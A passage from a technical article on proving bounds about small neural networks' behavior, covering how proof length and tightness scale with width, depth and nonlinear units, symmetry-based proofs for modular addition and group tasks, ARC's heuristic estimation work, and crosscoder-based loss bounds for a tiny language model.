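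The bounds also get looser. The cubic bound falls from 91.4% to 88.2%, and the bound from the best-performing sub-cubic proof falls from 67.4% to 62.2%. True accuracy barely changes, from an estimated 99.9% to 99.7%, so nearly all of the drop in the bounds comes from the proofs. Near ties cannot be the reason this time, because a random sequence is less likely to contain two numbers one apart when there are more numbers to choose from. The networks may separate neighboring numbers less cleanly when they represent twice as many in the same width of 32, but the published experiments do not test this.

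### What stayed fixed

Gross and colleagues did not vary the width, add a second layer or include nonlinear units. Going from k = 4 to k = 20 adds only 32 parameters for each new position, which increases the total parameter count by about 6%. The falling relative length therefore confirms how a longer input affects brute force, but gives almost no evidence about how a larger network affects the certificate.

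Relative to the network's size alone, the cubic proof got longer, from about 4,000 FLOPs per parameter at k = 4 to about 61,000 at k = 20.

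## How small errors add up with width and depth

The Max-of-k experiments don't show how a network's width or depth affects a certificate. But the table of attention scores in those networks is a product of several matrices, and a proof that tries to avoid multiplying them runs into a problem that should grow with both width and depth. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise, because the errors from parts with no known pattern build on each other.

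### A remainder that does no visible work

The strongest pattern in the attention table gives larger numbers more attention, and it is about 620 times as strong as the next. Gross told Filan that he thought replacing the table with this pattern alone slightly improved the network's performance. Interpretability researchers would usually conclude that the rest of the table does nothing.

A proof still has to bound it. The table is the product of four smaller matrices, two that convert tokens into internal numbers and two that belong to the attention head. Multiplying them out takes on the order of V²d operations, while the matrices contain only on the order of Vd numbers. Gross and colleagues therefore removed the strongest one or two patterns from each matrix and computed their combined effect exactly. What remains is the product of four leftover matrices, whose entries look like random draws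 from a bell curve.

The noise matters only if it can shift attention from one number to another, so the quantity to bound is the largest difference between two entries in the same row (the scores that go with one last number). In the network that the researchers studied most closely, it is just under 1.85. Raising a number by 1 changes its entry by about 7 in the same units. (The network divides these entries by √32 before using them, which turns the 7 into the 1.24 given earlier.) The noise is therefore worth about a quarter of a step. But finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the leftovers, and the methods that skip some of this work give much larger bounds:

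| Method | Work grows as | Bound | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four leftovers | V²d | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two groups, then bound the product of the two | Vd² | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| Multiply their largest singular values | Vd² | 43 | 6 |
| Bound the row differences one matrix at a time | Vd | 97 | 14 |
| Multiply their Frobenius norms | Vd | 2,732 | 390 |

The largest singular value of a matrix is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is easy to compute but usually much larger.

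The last column shows roughly how far below the largest number another number must be for the proof to establish that it gets less attention. With a bound of 97, the gap must be about 14, and only about 40% of four-number sequences have every smaller number at least that far below the largest. Accuracy proofs that handle the attention table this way certify about 32% of sequences on average. With a bound of 2,732, the gap would have to be 390, but the numbers only run from 0 to 63, so the proof could certify only sequences that repeat a single number. Some of the published strategies certify about as few, roughly 57 of the 16.8 million sequences, because they use a crude bound on a different table.

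Gross and colleagues write that approximating each matrix separately overstates the error by orders of magnitude and leads to a trivial accuracy bound. This is true of the crudest method, but a more careful one, for which they report a figure of 32%, can keep some of the accuracy without doing more than Vd work on the attention table.

Filan asked why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices out, since this is much less work than trying every input. Gross agreed that it isn't that much work, even for a large network. But when there are nonlinear units between the matrices, the proof has to consider all the ways those units might interact, so multiplying everything out isn't feasible in a deep network.

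### How the loss grows

Suppose a number inside a network is the sum of d small errors, each of size e. A proof based on their sizes but not their signs must allow for all of them having the same sign, which gives a total of size d × e. If the signs are independent and equally likely to be plus or minus, the total is typically about e√d. With d = 1,024 and e = 0.01, the worst case is about 10 and the typical case is about 0.32. The probability of all 1,024 signs agreeing by chance, as the worst case requires, is 1 in 2¹⁰²³.

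The bound is therefore too large by a factor of √d. The next layer multiplies these numbers by its own weights and adds them up again. If the proof carries forward only the inflated sizes, it loses another factor of √d. After m layers, the bound exceeds the typical error by a factor of

(√d)ᵐ = d^(m/2)

The loss is about 5.7 for one layer of width 32 and about 2⁵⁰ for ten layers of width 1,024. Doubling the width of the ten-layer network would multiply the loss by 32, and doubling its depth would square it.

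The formula assumes that the errors are independent and similar in size, that each layer sums d terms once, and that the proof uses only the errors' sizes. Real layers contain several such sums. The attention table contains three, because it is a product of four matrices, so the formula predicts a loss of 32^(3/2), or about 180. The measured losses are about 23 for singular values, 52 for row differences and 1,500 for Frobenius norms. The formula seems to work as a rough guide, but nobody has measured the growth with depth. Gross and colleagues cover only the one-layer case, and they speculate that there is often no short explanation for why noise doesn't compound across layers.

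A longer proof can avoid much of this loss. Take a random d-by-d matrix with entries of typical size 1/√d, and define the length of a list of numbers as the square root of the sum of their squares. Multiplying by this matrix leaves the length of a typical list about the same and stretches the worst list by a factor of about 2. The matrix's Frobenius norm is √d. A proof that uses Frobenius norms therefore loses a factor of √d at every layer, while one that uses singular values loses a factor of only about 2. Over ten layers of width 1,024, using singular values reduces the loss from 2⁵⁰ to about 2¹⁰, with a further factor of up to 32 for turning a bound on the whole list into a bound on one number.

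However, Gross and colleagues know of no worst-case bound that is tighter than the Frobenius norm and takes less work to verify than a full singular value decomposition. For a d-by-d matrix, the decomposition takes about d³ operations, compared with d² for reading the weights. At a width of 1,024, a proof that uses it would need about a thousand times the work of a model-sized proof. This is tiny compared with checking every possible input, but for a claim about a finite dataset, it could cancel much of the reduction in work over checking each input directly.

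### Residual connections and normalization

The calculation changes in a transformer, where residual connections add each layer's output to the running list of numbers instead of replacing it. If an error in a layer's input changes its output by at most g times the error's size, the error in the running list grows by a factor of at most 1 + g. Over m layers, the bound grows as (1 + g)ᵐ, so it depends on how small a g the proof can establish.

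Suppose that each layer's response to a typical error is a tenth of the error's size, in the same ten-layer network of width 1,024. If the layers behave like random matrices, singular values give g = 0.2 and the bound grows about sixfold. Frobenius norms give g = 3.2 and the bound grows by about 2²¹, which is far better than 2⁵⁰ but still useless. So residual connections help a great deal if each layer makes only a small change and the proof can be long enough to show it. They also carry every layer's new errors through to the end. A hundred layers that each add an error of size e give a total of 100e at worst, or about 10e if the errors are independent.

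Most transformers also use normalization, which rescales each token's list of numbers to a standard size before a layer processes it. This limits the error, because two lists of the same size can differ by at most twice that size. But a bound at this limit is useless, since it allows the list to be anything at all. Normalization can also magnify errors, because it divides by the list's original size. If a proof can't rule out that this size is very small, it has to allow for the error being divided by a very small number. The Max-of-k networks have no normalization, and the published proofs don't deal with it.

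### Showing that directions barely overlap

Researchers may be able to fine-tune a network to suppress leftover noise that does nothing, but Gross pointed out to Filan that they can't remove interference from parts of the network that do important work on other inputs. This interference arises because a network can represent many more features than its width by giving them almost perpendicular directions.

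Random directions in a wide network are nearly always close to perpendicular. The overlap between two directions is their dot product, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions in a network of width d, the overlap is typically about 1/√d in size. But a proof about particular directions has to show that no two of them are close. Gross explained that the only known way to do this in general is to take the dot product of every pair, and that doing much better would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

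With 100,000 directions of width 1,024, there are about 5 billion pairs, and checking them all takes about 10¹³ FLOPs. Writing the directions down takes only about 10⁸ numbers. Checking a sample of pairs would not be enough for a proof, because two identical directions could be among the unchecked pairs.

Gross suggests choosing the directions systematically, so that a general argument covers every pair. One way is to divide 961 dimensions into 31 blocks of 31 and build each direction from a polynomial of degree at most 3, such as x³ + 2x + 5. For each x from 0 to 30, the remainder when the polynomial's value is divided by 31 gives the position in block x of an entry of 1/√31. All other entries are 0. Two different polynomials give the same remainder for at most three values of x, so no two directions overlap by more than 3/31, or about 0.1. The 31⁴ such polynomials give more than 900,000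 directions. Among the same number of random directions, the largest overlap would probably be about 0.24.

To check these directions, a proof only has to confirm that each one follows the recipe, so the work grows in proportion to the number of directions rather than its square.

Training doesn't choose directions by a recipe, however, so someone would have to rearrange the network without damaging it. Gross described this as a direction for research and reported no results. The signs problem would also remain. If 100 equally strong features are active at once and the proof uses only the fact that each pair overlaps by at most 0.1, its bound must allow for the other 99 producing nearly ten times the signal of the feature being read.

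### Estimating the noise instead of bounding it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concluded from the Max-of-k work that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. It argued that a proof must bound every interaction between parts of the network, even incidental ones, and that a lack of structure is very hard to prove. For example, the digits of π look random, but nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros.

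ARC proposes heuristic explanations, which assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. Such an explanation would estimate the sum of d errors as about e√d and revise this if someone found a pattern in the signs. ARC's explanation of the Max-of-k network roughly follows the cubic proof's analysis but approximates the error terms. ARC reports that the resulting estimate is much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds are.

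The leftovers from the attention table show what this approach gives up. When Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of the four leftover matrices with random values of the same typical size, the largest row difference was about 1.31. This is much closer to the true value of 1.85 than 43 or 97 is, but a proof that used it as a bound would be wrong because it is too low. The true value is about four standard deviations above what chance would produce, so some structure remained in what looked like noise. The researchers suspect that training tolerates more noise for larger numbers, because a large maximum tends to be further ahead of the runner-up.

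In 2025 ARC refocused its research on outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, as ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains. The clearest success so far is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, alternates matrix multiplications with nonlinear units and has no attention. The researchers gave these networks random weights and estimated each network's average output over inputs drawn from a bell curve, without running the network on any input.

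Their algorithm describes the numbers at each layer by their averages, how pairs vary together, and higher-order statistics that measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. It updates this description layer by layer and drops nearly all statistics above a chosen order K. For a fixed number of layers, the mean squared error falls as 1/dᴷ, where d is the width. Widening the network therefore improves these estimates, even though it loosens the worst-case bounds.

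The advantage over sampling also grows with width. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to d²/ε², while the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to d/ε², a factor of d less. Wu and colleagues proved this for networks of fixed depth whose nonlinear units apply polynomials, if the target error is small enough. Their experiments used the more common unit that turns negative numbers into zero. At a width of 256, the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The theory implies that it would do better than sampling again at a greater width, but how it scales with depth is still unclear.

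Even for random networks, one can't assume that everything is independent. Two different units vary together less as the network gets wider, but the variation of a single unit does not shrink. When the researchers removed the corrections that account for this, the error stopped falling with width. They needed a detailed theoretical analysis to choose what to ignore.

The method looks most useful for rare events. Wu and colleagues used about as much compute as 5,695 samples to estimate the probability that an output passes a high threshold. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,695, but the algorithm's relative error stayed below 30% for events a hundred times rarer. Their guarantee is an average over random choices of weights, so an individual estimate can be wrong without warning. A certificate would also cover such rare events, and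 it would hold for the particular network.

The result also doesn't cover trained networks. In its post about the result, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC compares the goal to a proof by induction in which random networks are part of the base case, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. The gap currently looks very large. The random networks with four hidden layers have about 330,000 weights, but *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters for which ARC would consider merely matching sampling a major research breakthrough.

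Wu and colleagues expect that an estimator for trained networks will need information about how training selected the weights, so that it can separate the structured part of the weights from the random part. An estimator that had to read the whole training history could take about as much compute as training itself. The method also needs a mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulated physics but not for ordinary text.

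It is also unclear whether every striking behavior has a short explanation. ARC's unproven computational no-coincidence conjecture is, roughly, that if a network has a property too unlikely to be a coincidence, the property has a short explanation that a computer can check efficiently. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain wide random networks as a test case because their outputs are nearly independent.

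Proofs could also be combined with estimates. Gross told Filan that he thinks of heuristic arguments as a way to use proofs for the structured parts of a network and sampling or default assumptions for the rest. Filan suggested computing a few randomly chosen entries of the leftover product and drawing a statistical conclusion about the others. This doesn't assume that the weights are random, only that the entries are chosen at random. It could give a good estimate of the average size of the noise, but it would probably miss a single large entry. In the 64-by-64 attention table, a sample of 64 entries has less than a 2% chance of including any particular one. Gross liked the idea but hadn't worked out how to combine the samples when several paths through the network share the same matrices.

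### Discarding detail scale by scale

Physicists often predict how a material will behave without tracking its atoms. They use renormalization, a set of methods that repeatedly average over the finest details and work out how the remaining description must change. Some details, which physicists call relevant, become more important with each step, while others fade and can be safely ignored. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose a similar approach for neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*.

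If this worked, it would address the compounding directly. Suppose each layer adds a new error of size e and at least halves any error it receives. The total error could never exceed 2e, however deep the network is. The proof would need to show that each layer at least halves every possible error of the kind the proof ignores, and bounds that are quick to compute, like the Frobenius norm, would usually fail to show this. Renormalization might identify a class of errors for which it is easier to show.

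It is hard to know what to average over. In a physical material, distance provides a natural scale, and nearby particles interact more strongly than distant ones. A language model has several possible scales, such as the length of a stretch of text or the strength of a pattern in its activations, and these may differ. Interpretability tools can also impose their own scale. For example, when researchers let a tool find more features, a general "scientist" feature may split into separate features for Einstein and Turing. Greenspan and colleagues warn that using a scale that doesn't match how the network works could produce a description that is hard to understand and offers no guarantee.

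Their paper is a research agenda. They aim for "guarantees—or at least diagnostics" about when one can ignore fine details, and they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict physics sense. Researchers could use a diagnostic to decide where to look for structure, but a certificate would still need a bound on the effect of the details they ignored.

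## Nonlinear units that multiply cases, and symmetries that merge them

The Max-of-k proofs can resort to multiplying the matrices together, but nonlinear units prevent this in most networks. Gross told Filan that these units seem to be the hardest part of a network to compress. In the worst case, they make the number of cases grow exponentially with width. In two toy tasks, however, researchers found structure that lets one calculation cover every input.

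### Why a nonlinear unit splits a proof

Ten 128-by-128 matrices contain 163,840 weights. If nothing comes between them, one can multiply them into a single matrix of 16,384 numbers that has the same effect on every input. This takes about 38 million FLOPs, however many inputs there are. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that nonlinear units between the matrices prevent this. All the weights then matter separately, and the complexity grows exponentially with depth.

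The usual nonlinear unit in this research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which is on when its input is positive and passes that number along, and is otherwise off and outputs zero. If a proof fixes which ReLUs are on, it can delete the others and multiply the matrices out as before. But the result holds only for inputs that produce the same activation pattern, meaning the same list of on and off units. Each new pattern gives a different matrix, which the proof has to treat as a separate case.

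Take three ReLUs that read two numbers, x and y. The first is on when x is positive, the second when y is positive, and the third when x + y is greater than 1. Three on-off units have 2³ = 8 patterns, but one of these can't occur, because two negative numbers can't add up to more than 1. Each unit switches along a straight line in the plane, and three lines cut a plane into at most seven regions. In general, N ReLUs that read m numbers have at most

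C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, m)

patterns, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the N units. If m stays fixed, this grows only as a power of N. But a wider transformer usually has more ReLUs and also a longer list of numbers for each of them to read. The networks that Yip and colleagues studied have 512 ReLUs reading 128 numbers, and four to one is a common ratio in larger models too.

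| ReLUs (N) | Numbers read (m) | All on-off combinations | Patterns possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 100 | 2 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 5,051 |
| 512 | 128 | 2⁵¹² | about 2⁴¹¹ |
| 1,024 | 128 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | about 2⁵⁵² |
| 1,024 | 256 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | about 2⁸²⁶ |

When N is four times m, the bound is roughly 2 to the power 0.81N, so the limit on m reduces the exponent by less than a fifth. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of possible patterns.

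This count is for one layer and one token. A token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries only 15.6 bits, so a proof that checked every possible pattern would be far longer than one that checked every input. The patterns that occur can't outnumber the inputs, but a proof limited to those patterns still needs an efficient way to establish which ones occur, and a reason to handle many of them together.

### What general-purpose verifiers do

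Gross described the earlier state of the art to Filan as interval propagation and case analysis. Interval propagation starts with a range for each input and works out a range for each number in the network, layer by layer. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). This sum is the absolute value of x, so it lies between 0 and 1. Interval propagation gives each ReLU a range of 0 to 1 and adds them to get 0 to 2, because it doesn't take into account that the two ReLUs are never positive at the same time.

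Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this, because one unit is off in each half and the range is 0 to 1 in both. A branch-and-bound verifier computes a range for the whole problem, splits the problem if that range is too wide to settle the question, and keeps splitting only the parts that remain unsettled. If 30 units could each be on or off, the verifier might still need 2³⁰ cases, or about a billion.

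Verifiers avoid most of these splits by looking at a small neighborhood of one input, where many units stay on or stay off. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes adversarial robustness as the property researchers have studied most with these tools. This typically means that small changes to a given input don't change the network's answer. Such a guarantee applies only within the neighborhood, and covering a whole input space with neighborhoods would bring back the exponential growth in cases.

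There is also a general reason to doubt that a better verifier could always find a short proof. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a given property is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where a yes answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class.

It is easy to see how a network can encode a hard puzzle. Let the inputs x, y and z each be 0 or 1, and consider the condition "x or not-y or z". The expression

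1 − ReLU(1 − x − (1 − y) − z)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A network with one ReLU for each of 1,000 conditions can add up the results. Its output reaches 1,000 only if some choice of inputs satisfies every condition at once. A certificate that the output always stays below 1,000 is therefore a proof that the puzzle has no solution.

Proof length doesn't include the search for a proof, but the hardness result also bears on length. A violating input is a short proof that a property fails, while a certificate has to show that no such input exists. If every true property had a certificate whose length grew at most polynomially with the network's size, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists don't believe. So some networks probably have true properties with no short certificate. This is a worst-case result, and trained networks may be much easier to certify.

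### Certifying a circuit

Interpretability researchers often claim that a small part of a network, called a circuit, accounts for some behavior. They usually test this by ablation on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use verifiers to certify that the circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's for every input in a small neighborhood of each chosen example.

To do this, they place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, feed both the same input, and use an existing verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. They can also let the omitted parts take any values those parts could produce on some input in a given region. This is milder than Gross and colleagues' pessimal ablation because it rules out values that no input in the region could cause. Hadad and colleagues report that, in experiments on standard vision models, their circuits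 keep their guarantees, while tiny changes to the input can break circuits found by sampling.

Hadad and colleagues also want the circuits to be small. Their simplest method goes through the components and removes each one if the guarantee still holds without it. This takes about one verifier run per component, or about 1,000 runs for 1,000 components. Making sure that no single remaining component can be removed can take up to about a million runs. Even then, two components that cancel each other might remain, because removing either one alone would break the circuit. They acknowledge that each run may take a lot of computation. Verifiers can give exact answers only if the network and the property are built from straight-line pieces, and in practice they often compute approximate bounds instead.

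None of this makes the certificate short, because the verifier has to analyze the full network plus a copy of the circuit, which is more work than analyzing the network alone. A small circuit may be easier for a person to understand, but the proof that it matches the network can still have a huge number of cases.

### ReLUs as boxes under a curve

Yip and colleagues avoided the case split for one kind of network, a one-layer transformer with fixed attention followed by a layer of 512 ReLUs. The network adds two whole numbers from 0 to 58 and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. There are only 3,481 possible inputs, and earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer by running it on all of them.

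The network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. It does this at a few different frequencies, and each ReLU works mainly with one of them. For a frequency k (which includes the factor 2π/59), the number a sits at the angle ka. The attention step averages the positions of the two inputs a and b, which gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2. The network needs the angle k(a + b) to output the right answer, so the ReLUs have to double the angle from the attention step.

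Each ReLU i has its own angle φᵢ. It is on when the averaged point lies in the half of the circle that φᵢ picks out. Its effect on the score of a possible answer c depends on the cosine of kc + 2φᵢ, so the angle on the output side is twice the angle on the input side. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, this relation is almost exact. Leaving aside a factor that depends only on a − b, the ReLUs for one frequency together compute

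Σᵢ wᵢ · ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φᵢ)] · cos(kc + 2φᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of unit i. This is how one estimates the area under a curve with rectangles. Each ReLU supplies one rectangle of width wᵢ, whose height is the value of the curve at φᵢ. With infinitely many ReLUs, the sum would become an integral over the whole circle, which works out exactly to

(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the right answer.

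A proof can now bound the difference between the rectangles and the integral without checking which ReLUs are on. The curve changes with a, b and c, but its slope never exceeds 2. The error within a rectangle is therefore at most 2 times the distance from φᵢ, integrated over the rectangle's width. The proof sums these bounds over the ReLUs once, and the total holds for every input and every possible answer.

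A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value. The first part is linear, so a table can handle it. Yip and colleagues apply this bound to the second part, which needs the integral. They then add an allowance for output angles that aren't exactly double the input angles. The table gives errors as fractions of the integral's average size, so a bound of 1 would be no better than assuming that the absolute-value part contributes nothing.

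| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error, from trying every input | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Proven bound | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Part of the bound due to inexact doubling | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The bounds are informative but 10 to 16 times the true errors. Gross told Filan that rectangles that are too high in one place can offset rectangles that are too low in another. He and his colleagues knew which points the network used, but not why these errors cancel as well as they do. A proof that can't show the cancellation has to add up the errors as if none of them cancelled.

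The method works on many other networks of the same design. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of them with different random seeds. In 100, every ReLU has the same main frequency on its input and output sides. These 100 networks use 358 frequencies in total, and the true errors are below 10% for 295 of them. For these 295, the median bound on the integral part is 47% of the integral's average size.

This does not certify the network's accuracy, because the bound covers only the main frequency of each ReLU. It neglects several smaller terms, including the secondary frequencies, which help the network when the main signal is weak. The researchers wanted a proof that takes time proportional to the number of parameters in the layer plus the number of inputs. They achieved this for the integral bound, but they left for later a description of the whole network that a proof can check in linear time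 and a bound on the scores that includes every term.

### What a wider layer would do

Every network in the study had 512 ReLUs, so the researchers did not measure how the error depends on width. The bound itself gives a prediction. The part of the curve that needs the integral repeats after half a circle, which lets a proof lay the rectangles from the two halves over each other. If n ReLUs share a frequency and their rectangles are evenly spaced, the bound on the error is then

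π²/n

Twice as many ReLUs would halve it. At frequency 12, the average spacing between angles implies about 116 ReLUs. Even spacing would give an error bound of about 10% of the integral's average size, while the real network's uneven rectangles give about 54%. (The inexact doubling accounts for the other 16 percentage points in the table.)

How fast the bound falls in practice would depend on how evenly a wider network spreads its ReLUs' angles. If each angle were independent and random, uneven spacing would shift the rectangles away from the points where the ReLUs sample the curve. The bound would then shrink only as 1/√n, so halving it would take four times as many ReLUs. The part due to inexact doubling wouldn't shrink unless training also made the doubling more exact. A wider network might also use its extra ReLUs for new frequencies, which would leave n unchanged. Most of the 151 networks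 have three to five frequencies.

As width grows, the bound here gets tighter at a given number of FLOPs per parameter, but the proof doesn't get relatively shorter, because the number of weights again cancels out of the compression ratio. But in the linear parts of a network, worst-case bounds on leftover noise get looser with width. The bound for the ReLUs tightens because their angles follow a known pattern, and adding more ReLUs fills in the same curve.

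### One case for 14,400 inputs

Gross told Filan that the integral argument depends on a symmetry. An integral around a full circle is the same wherever it starts. In the network, moving to a different answer has the same effect as reassigning the rectangles to different ReLUs, so the proof only has to show once that the right answer gets a positive score. Gross said this argument hardly depends on which nonlinear unit the network uses, and that it inspired a study of tasks with richer symmetries.

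That study is *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024). In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that you can combine and undo. The paper's main example is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the one rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order, so it has 120² = 14,400 possible inputs. It has one layer of 128 ReLUs.

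In the networks that fit the researchers' explanation, the ReLUs come in families. A typical family uses five vectors, one for each card, and rearranging the cards rearranges the vectors in the same way. Each of the 25 ordered pairs of vectors has its own ReLU or small set of ReLUs. Changing an input changes which ReLU handles which pair. But because every pair has a ReLU, the sum over the family stays the same, apart from a matching change in which answer gets which score. An answer's score therefore depends only on how it differs from the right answer.

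This reduces 14,400 inputs to one. The proof builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly and runs it on a single input, such as two rearrangements that leave the cards in place. In the idealized network, the right answer must lead the runner-up by the same amount on every other input. The proof then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealized network's scores on each input. If this distance is smaller than the lead, the real network must be right on that input.

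With G operations and N ReLUs, brute force takes time proportional to NG³, and the proof takes time proportional to NG². The number of ReLUs again cancels in the ratio, so for five cards the theoretical compression ratio is 120, and the relative length is about 0.75. The measured gain was much smaller. The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, so fixed overheads probably matter a lot at this size. If the same explanation held for a larger group, the compression ratio would grow in proportion to G, and the relative length would fall toward two thirds.

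Because of the symmetry, checking the idealized network takes almost no work, so nearly all the work is in comparing it with the real one. Gross told Filan that the techniques for this comparison carried over unchanged from Max-of-k to both later studies. The explanation differs from task to task, but the same calculation may work for tying each one to a particular set of weights.

### Where the group proof fails

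Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card task. All of them have a true accuracy of essentially 100%, but the proven lower bound on accuracy averages 50.4%. The bound is at least 95% for 45 networks and 0% for most of the others.

Results between the extremes are rare because the proof has merged all the inputs. It compares the network's distance from its idealized version on each input with the same lead, so the network tends to pass on every input or fail on every input, depending on how large that distance is. In Max-of-k, where the proof had many separate cases, a loose step usually reduced the proven accuracy only partially.

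The researchers inspected the networks and found that 45 of the 100 don't fit the explanation. In some, the ReLUs of one family read the vectors along different directions when they should share one. These networks also have worse loss and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck in a poor solution. In others, the family lacks ReLUs for some pairs, so changing an input does change the sum. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum roughly as the modular addition network approximates an integral. The 55 networks that fit have an average bound of 91.7%, which accounts for almost all of the overall average, so the bounds for the other 45 must be close to zero.

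An earlier explanation of the same task did worse. It was right that each ReLU treats certain groups of rearrangements alike, but it left many details of the weights unspecified. When Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof and assumed the worst values for those details, the proof certified 0% for every network. The earlier researchers had supported their explanation by altering parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues repeated these tests on a network for addition modulo 53, where the explanation can't apply, and got results in the same direction.

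How well the approach works also depends on the group. For the 24 rearrangements of four cards, 48% of networks didn't fit the explanation, and for another group with 60 operations, 78% didn't. Missing pairs were the more common problem in groups that need many vectors for their size. For the 60-operation group, the researchers doubled the number of ReLUs to 256 and changed a training setting to try to fill in the missing pairs, but saw no significant effect. This is weak evidence about width, since they changed two things at once, but it gives no sign that a wider network becomes more symmetric by itself. The proofs also didn't give useful bounds on loss, which depends on the network's confidence as well as whether it is right.

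### Would synonyms do the same for language?

Adding on a circle and rearranging cards are tasks about symmetry, so it isn't surprising that networks trained on them are symmetric. When Filan raised this, Gross answered that the useful part of the symmetry is more general. Some details of the input are irrelevant in the same way across many inputs. He expects a language model to treat synonyms alike, so a proof could merge them into one case, but he reported no test of this.

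Merging synonyms would save little more than merging pairs of tokens that differ only in capitalization, which leaves GPT-2's relative length at 0.94. With sets of five interchangeable tokens, the relative length would still be 0.85 for long inputs. Reducing it to 0.5 would require grouping the whole vocabulary into about 224 kinds averaging 224 interchangeable tokens each, far more than ordinary synonyms provide.

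The symmetry in the group task is also stronger than the one between synonyms, which only lets a proof merge inputs that should have the same answer. In the group task, when the input changes, the right answer changes too, and the network's scores change to match, so the proof can merge inputs with different answers. A closer parallel in language would be swapping the names in a story, so that "Mary" becomes the right answer wherever "John" was before. If a model handled all names the same way, one case could cover every choice of names.

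In both examples, the symmetry would have to be close to exact. "Big" and "large" often mean the same thing, but a model that predicts text well should react differently to "big sister" and "large sister". A proof that merges the two words has to allow for the largest difference they can make in any context and track it through every later layer of nonlinear units. Ladner and Althoff's certificates already cover synonym swaps, but only within one sentence at a time. The group networks had an exactly symmetric task and essentially perfect accuracy, but 45 of the 100 were still too irregular for the proof.

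Sampling could at least rule out bad candidates with little compute. One could swap two supposed synonyms in many different texts and record the largest change in the model's output. Any proof that merges the two words would have to allow at least that much error, so a single text where the swap changes the output greatly would be enough to show that the merger introduces too much error.

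## Feature interactions and the attempt on language models

For each toy task so far, researchers worked out by hand what the network does and then wrote a proof. Nobody could do this for everything a language model has learned. *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes a way to automate the work by training a second network to split the language model's internal numbers into features, then using a fixed recipe to turn those features into a proof. So far, the recipe gives a vacuous bound for a whole language model, even a tiny one.

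### One dictionary for all layers

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a token at a given layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite these activations as a sum of a few features. Its encoder computes which features are present and how strongly, and its decoder adds up their directions to approximate the original activations. The full set of features, called the dictionary, is usually larger than the number of activations, but only a few features are active on any one token.

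An SAE covers one layer, so it doesn't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for many layers. It reads activations from all of them, produces one short list of active features, and uses a separate decoder for each layer to turn the list into that layer's activations. The same list approximates the whole computation on a token. Gross told Filan that crosscoders excited him because one can get very close to a proof from their output almost automatically.

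The main experiments use TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. It has a width of 768 and four blocks, each with an attention layer and a layer of nonlinear units. The crosscoder reads 17 points inside the model. Its dictionary has 1,536 features, with about 20 active on each token. Training the crosscoder on 2.1 million stories took less than three hours on one GPU.

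### Turning features into a bound

The theorem is an upper bound on the model's average loss over a finite dataset. The proof starts with an encoded copy of the dataset, which lists the active features and their strengths for every token. Making this copy requires running the model on the whole dataset, but that counts as part of finding the proof, as the training does. A badly encoded token would loosen the bound without making it false, so the encoding does not have to be checked.

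The next step is to compute the loss that the features imply. The proof decodes each list straight to the last layer and skips everything in between. To keep the mathematics simple, the paper treats loss as the distance between the final activations and the correct output y:

loss ≤ ‖W_N u − y‖ + ‖a_N − W_N u‖

Here u is the list of feature strengths, W_N u is the last layer's activations as decoded from u, and a_N is the layer's actual activations. The first term is the implied loss. The second is the gap between the crosscoder and the model, which the proof has to bound without running the model.

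At the input, the proof can measure this gap directly, by decoding the features to the first layer and comparing the result with the real activations. It then carries the gap forward one layer at a time. After layer l, the gap is at most

κ_l · ε_(l−1) + ‖f_l(W_(l−1) u) − W_l u‖

where ε_(l−1) is the gap before the layer, f_l is the layer's computation, and κ_l is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify an error. The second term is new error. It compares what the layer does to the crosscoder's version of its input with the crosscoder's version of its output.

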